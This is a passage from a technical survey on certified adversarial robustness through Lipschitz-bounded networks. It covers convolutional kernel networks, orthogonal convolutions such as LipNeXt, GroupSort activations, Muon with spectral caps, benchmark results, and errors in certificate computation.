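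The certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least some $\varepsilon$. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true accuracy under the worst perturbation lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under a practical attack.

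### Convolutional kernel networks

Convolutional kernel networks replace Bietti and Mairal's infinite-dimensional representation $\Phi$ with one that a computer can store. Mairal explains the construction. Each layer has a set of anchor points, which are patches of length 1 that serve as filters. After the kernel mapping of a patch $z$, the network keeps only the projection of $\varphi(z)$ onto the subspace spanned by the mapped anchor points. If the anchor points are the columns of a matrix $Z$, the coordinates of the projection are

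$$\psi(z)=\|z\|\;\kappa(Z^\top Z)^{-1/2}\;\kappa\!\left(\frac{Z^\top z}{\|z\|}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ acts on each entry separately. The product $Z^\top z$ is an ordinary set of filter responses, and $\kappa$ does the work of an activation function. The matrix $\kappa(Z^\top Z)^{-1/2}$ corrects for the overlap between anchor points, and ordinary CNNs have nothing like it.

Neither the kernel mapping nor the projection can increase the distance between two patches, so $\|\psi(z)-\psi(z')\|\le\|z-z'\|$. For example, with $\kappa(u)=e^{u-1}$ and the single anchor point $(1,0)$, the patches $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 1.12 apart after the kernel mapping and 0.63 apart after the projection. The inequality holds for any anchor points, so SGD can train them without constraints.

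The last layer is linear, with weights $w$, so the score's Lipschitz constant is at most $\|w\|$ at any depth. By the previous section's argument about penalties, adding $0.01\|w\|^2$ to a two-class logistic loss guarantees $\|w\|\le8.3$ for any network whose penalized loss is no higher than the zero network's. The same penalty on the spectral norms of an 11-layer CNN guarantees only that their product is below 25,000. The deformation bound also applies, because the projection treats each position separately and never magnifies an error from an earlier layer.

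In 2019, Mairal reported that a two-layer convolutional kernel network reached about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, using a 300,000-dimensional representation and anchor points chosen to approximate the kernel. Deeper networks with anchor points trained by backpropagation reached 92% with simple augmentation. In the same year, Bietti and colleagues reported 91% for an ordinary VGG-11 and 93% for a ResNet-18. The training conditions weren't matched, but convolutional kernel networks were clearly competitive with ordinary CNNs of that time. Mairal's figures don't include $\|w\|$ or certified radii, so they show that the design can be accurate, but not how stable the accurate networks were.

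### An orthogonal convolution

Another approach keeps the usual stack of trained layers but caps each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. The whole network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is also at most 1.

Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W=I$. Luo and colleagues show that such a layer leaves every distance unchanged, since $\|W(x-y)\|^2=(x-y)^\top W^\top W(x-y)=\|x-y\|^2$. A limit on the spectral norm alone would let the other stretch factors shrink. If ten layers each halved differences in some direction, the gap between two classes in that direction would shrink to about a thousandth of its original size.

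Making a convolution orthogonal is harder than making a single matrix orthogonal, because the layer reuses its filters at every position. Trockman and Kolter solved this in 2021 by making the layer's matrix of Fourier coefficients preserve length at each frequency. Their layer has as many output channels as input channels and works as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the trainable filters to get a matrix $\hat\theta_\omega$ for each frequency $\omega$.
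2. Compute $A_\omega=\hat\theta_\omega-\hat\theta_\omega^*$, where the star means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. This gives $A_\omega^*=-A_\omega$.
3. Compute the Cayley transform, $Q_\omega=(I-A_\omega)(I+A_\omega)^{-1}$.
4. Multiply the image's coefficients at each frequency by $Q_\omega$, then transform back to pixels.

The two factors of $Q_\omega$ commute, and taking the conjugate transpose swaps $I-A_\omega$ with $I+A_\omega$, so the factors in the product cancel and $Q_\omega^*Q_\omega = I$. This holds for every value of the trainable filters, so SGD can update them without constraint.

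The filter $(1,-1)$ on the ring of four pixels has Fourier coefficients $0$, $1-i$, $2$ and $1+i$. Subtracting each coefficient's conjugate gives $0$, $-2i$, $0$ and $2i$, and the Cayley transform turns these into $1$, $-0.6+0.8i$, $1$ and $-0.6-0.8i$. All four have absolute value 1, so the new layer preserves the norm of every wave. Its filter in pixels is $(0.2,\,0.4,\,0.8,\,-0.4)$. Starting from $(1,-10)$ would give different weights, but the layer would still preserve the norm of every wave.

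The new filter covers the whole ring, even though the original covered only two pixels. Sliding such a wide filter over every position of a large image would take too much computation, so the layer does its multiplications in the Fourier domain. For a 32×32 image with 64 channels, each training step needs 1,024 inversions of 64×64 matrices per layer. After training, the program can store the matrices $Q_\omega$, but it still has to transform the image to and from the Fourier domain in every layer.

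*LipNeXt* avoids the Fourier transform. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a small filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the mixed channels one pixel up, down, left or right, and then undoes the mixing. Together these three steps are a convolution with a cross-shaped 3×3 filter, because the same weights apply at every position, although the paper calls the design convolution-free.

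One optimiser keeps the mixing matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by small rotations instead of adding a gradient step. It approximates each rotation by the first few terms of a series. If every step rotates by 0.03 radians and the series stops at the second-order term, lengths grow by about one part in ten million per step, or 0.1% over 10,000 steps. The optimiser therefore resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

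### Activations that keep the signal

A ReLU never increases distances, so it doesn't break the limit. But it removes the signal from inactive units, and the orthogonal layers can't amplify the remaining signal to compensate.

The standard example is the absolute value function $|x|$. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that no stack of ReLU layers, each with spectral norm at most 1, can represent it with its full slope, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. Without the limit, two ReLUs can compute it as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, using weights $(1,-1)$ in the first layer and $(1,1)$ in the second. Each layer then has spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Dividing both by $\sqrt2$ to meet the limit gives $\tfrac12|x|$, which halves every score gap and hence every certified radius.

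GroupSort replaces the ReLU by dividing a layer's units into small groups and sorting the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the norm of the vector. For example, if the first layer outputs $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a second layer with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ returns exactly $|x|$. LipNeXt gets a similar effect by taking the absolute value of some channels and leaving the others unchanged.

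Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for perturbations measured by the largest change to any single pixel, and doesn't transfer directly to Euclidean length.

ReLUs can also work if the layer adds its input back. One such layer computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top\max(0,\;\theta x+b),$$

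which has Lipschitz constant 1 for any weights $\theta$ and bias $b$. With a single input, $\theta=1$ and $b=0$, it computes $x-2\max(0,x)=-|x|$ with the full slope. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate any scalar function of Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. The corresponding question for networks with several outputs is open.

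### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the strongest results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and BRONet, an orthogonal convolutional network from 2025. Radii are Euclidean distances, measured with pixel values between 0 and 1. The radii 0.14 and 0.42 are the benchmark values 36/255 and 108/255, rounded.

| Test set | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
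|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 87.2 | 0.14 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 87.2 | 0.42 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7 | 0.14 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7 | 0.42 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025 | 52.3 | 0.14 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0 | 0.14 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0 | 1 | 22.4 |

All these networks except LipNeXt on ImageNet were also trained on images from a diffusion model. Without those images, the best LipNeXt accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 85.0%, with 73.2% certified at radius 0.14. The last row is a separate network that Hu and colleagues trained for the larger radius.

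On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 5.5 points in accuracy on unchanged images but by only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42, with more than seven times as many weights. Without the artificial images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights raised accuracy on unchanged images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small training set.

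### Muon with weight decay

An optimiser can also enforce a limit, without any change to the network. Muon's updates replace all the stretch factors of the momentum matrix with 1, so each update has a known spectral norm. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly at every step instead of adding a penalty to the objective. With step size $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the two together give

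$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta\,U_t,\qquad \|U_t\|\le1.$$

Suppose that $\eta\lambda\le1$ and $\|W_t\|\le1/\lambda$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|W_{t+1}\|\le(1-\eta\lambda)\frac1\lambda+\eta=\frac1\lambda.$$

If a layer's norm starts within the limit, it stays there after every step, by induction. If it starts above the limit, each step multiplies the excess by at most $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the excess at least halves about every 350 steps.

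The limit depends on the size of the updates but not on the data or the loss, so it holds even for random labels. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that the polynomial Muon uses to approximate its update must never produce a stretch factor above 1. If the factors reached 1.2, the limit would be $1.2/\lambda$. For plain SGD, $U_t$ is the gradient, which has no fixed maximum. For Adam, an update that changes every weight of a 512×512 layer by the same amount $\eta$ can have a spectral norm of $512\eta$, so the same argument gives a much looser limit of $512/\lambda$.

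With Muon and a weight decay of $\lambda=0.1$, each layer has a spectral norm of at most 10, so the product over ten layers is at most $10^{10}$. A score gap of 10 then gives a certified radius of $7\times10^{-10}$. The limit is valid but too loose to be useful in practice. It is even weaker for a CNN, because Muon limits the norm of the reshaped filters instead of the layer's true norm. Setting $\lambda=1$ would lower the limit for each matrix to 1, but with a learning rate of $\eta=0.02$, every step would then shrink all the weights by 2%.

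Newhouse and colleagues designed a gentler method, the spectral soft cap, which shrinks large stretch factors much more than small ones. After each Muon step, it applies $\sigma\mapsto\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$ and then $\sigma\mapsto\sigma+\alpha\sigma^3$ to every stretch factor $\sigma$ of a layer, using only matrix multiplications. With $\alpha=0.1$, a factor of 1 falls to 0.973, while a factor of 0.1 falls by less than a millionth. If a Muon step of size 0.02 raises the largest factor from 1 to 1.02, the cap lowers it to 0.99. They prove that a suitable $\alpha$ always exists for Muon but make no such claim for Adam.

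Two fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 both reached about 45% accuracy. One trained with Adam and weight decay and had a Lipschitz bound of 7,619. The other trained with Muon and the soft cap, had a bound of 15.2, and kept more of its accuracy under strong attacks. The optimiser and the cap changed together, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. In a broader sweep of 2,400 runs, weight decay and spectral normalisation reached lower losses at lower bounds with Muon than with Adam.

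### Transformers with enforced limits

Newhouse and colleagues applied these methods to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its attention layers compute weighted averages of their inputs, and the weights depend on products of those inputs, so the slope grows with the input's size. Newhouse and colleagues used a modified form of attention that has a finite constant.

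A transformer with 2 million weights reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. A transformer with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. It matched the ordinary transformer only when the layer limits were relaxed so far that the bound for the whole network reached $10^{264}$.

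In the network with that enormous bound, the largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of real text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The layer limits evidently affected typical behaviour, although their product was too large to give a useful guarantee.

### Overfitting under a spectral limit

A small spectral norm also doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a linear classifier with a weight matrix, trained with an idealised full-batch form of Muon. Each input contains a signal shared by its class and a random pattern of its own, called a shortcut. Some training labels are wrong, and the classifier can fit those only by memorising shortcuts.

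If the shortcuts all share one direction in the matrix, spectral gradient descent can predict new labels almost perfectly while ordinary gradient descent is close to chance. If they spread over many directions, ordinary gradient descent can do better, because spectral gradient descent gives every direction in its update the same strength, and 100 separate shortcuts together can outweigh the signal.

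Their theorem also shows why the spectral norm is the wrong norm to limit here. With $n$ dispersed shortcuts, the memorising part of the final matrix has $n$ equal stretch factors. If each is 1, the spectral norm is 1. But this classifier maps a whole matrix to a single score, so its Lipschitz constant is the square root of the sum of the squared factors, which is 10 for 100 shortcuts.

Braun and colleagues found that stopping early can avoid the problem. After a single step, their model can fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still predict new labels well, but further training makes its predictions worse. The model has no hidden layers and was trained without weight decay, so the result is a reason for caution about Muon but doesn't show how CNNs behave.

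### The cost in accuracy and computing time

Critics most often object that fixed limits reduce accuracy. LipNeXt's 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to that of an ordinary ResNet-18, but LipNeXt needed 512 million weights and artificial training images to reach it. On ImageNet, its 57.0% is far below the roughly 76% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

The difficulty comes from training with cross-entropy, which rewards large score gaps, rather than from the limit of 1 itself. Dividing the scores of any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same labels. Suppose two images with different labels are 0.5 apart. With $L=1$, the correct labels' leads in score on the two images can add up to at most 0.71. If the leads are equal and there are two classes, the network gives each correct label a probability of at most 59%. With $L=32$, the probability can exceed 99.99%.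 Training under the tighter limit therefore keeps adjusting the network to fit such pairs, at the expense of other images.

Chiron and colleagues found that a network limited to $L=1$ was much less accurate than one limited to $L=32$. Their method adjusts the limit $L$ during training until the predicted probabilities match the actual accuracy. This picks a sensible compromise automatically, but raising $L$ still tends to improve accuracy at the expense of robustness.

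More data and larger networks help to some extent. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about five points. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The gain from width fits the law of robustness, under which a network needs many parameters to fit data smoothly.

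Computing time is a weaker objection than it was. LipNeXt with a billion weights takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports that they run about 10% slower than ordinary convolutions on ImageNet, although this is its developers' own figure. After training, a certificate needs only the scores from a single pass through the network. The main alternative, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, so each prediction needs many passes. It works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

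### Small radii and other kinds of change

The certified radii are small. A perturbation of length 0.42 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about 2 steps out of 255. On a 224×224 photograph, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly changes each value by less than one step. But a perturbation of length 1 could instead change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, and the guarantee covers both these cases and every perturbation between them.

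Adversarial training appears to make networks more robust than these methods do. The 20 networks in Bunzel's collection averaged 76% on CIFAR-10 under attacks of length 0.5, whereas LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at 0.42. However, a stronger attack might lower the first figure and a tighter bound might raise the second, so the true difference in robustness could be much smaller than 20 points.

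Most certificates also cover only perturbations of limited Euclidean (ℓ2) length. The derivation works for other measures of perturbation size if we know the Lipschitz constant in the same measure. For a limit on the largest change in any pixel, for instance, $\sqrt2$ becomes 2. We can also convert a Euclidean certificate, because a change of at most $t$ to each of $d$ values has length at most $t\sqrt d$. A radius of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers every change of up to about 2 steps per value. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work in which such conversions gave the best certified results for per-pixel limits, but that work used randomised smoothing rather than Lipschitz networks.

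Neither reply deals with shifts and deformations, which can move an image a large Euclidean distance. Bietti and Mairal's deformation bound covers them, but it also requires small filters and suitable pooling. Convolutional kernel networks can meet those conditions by design. An orthogonal layer built with the Cayley transform may not meet them, because its filters can be as wide as the image.

### Errors in the certificates themselves

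A certificate is reliable only if the program computes it correctly. If power iteration stops early and underestimates the spectral norm by 2% in each of ten layers, the reported radius is 22% too large. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues formally checked the reference program for one family of certified networks and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST's test images at a radius of 1.58, although many of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

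Rounding can also invalidate a correctly proved guarantee, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic and computers use a limited number of digits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program. Someone who controls the weights can exploit rounding errors to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's method accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per image, but the published tests cover only fully connected networks.
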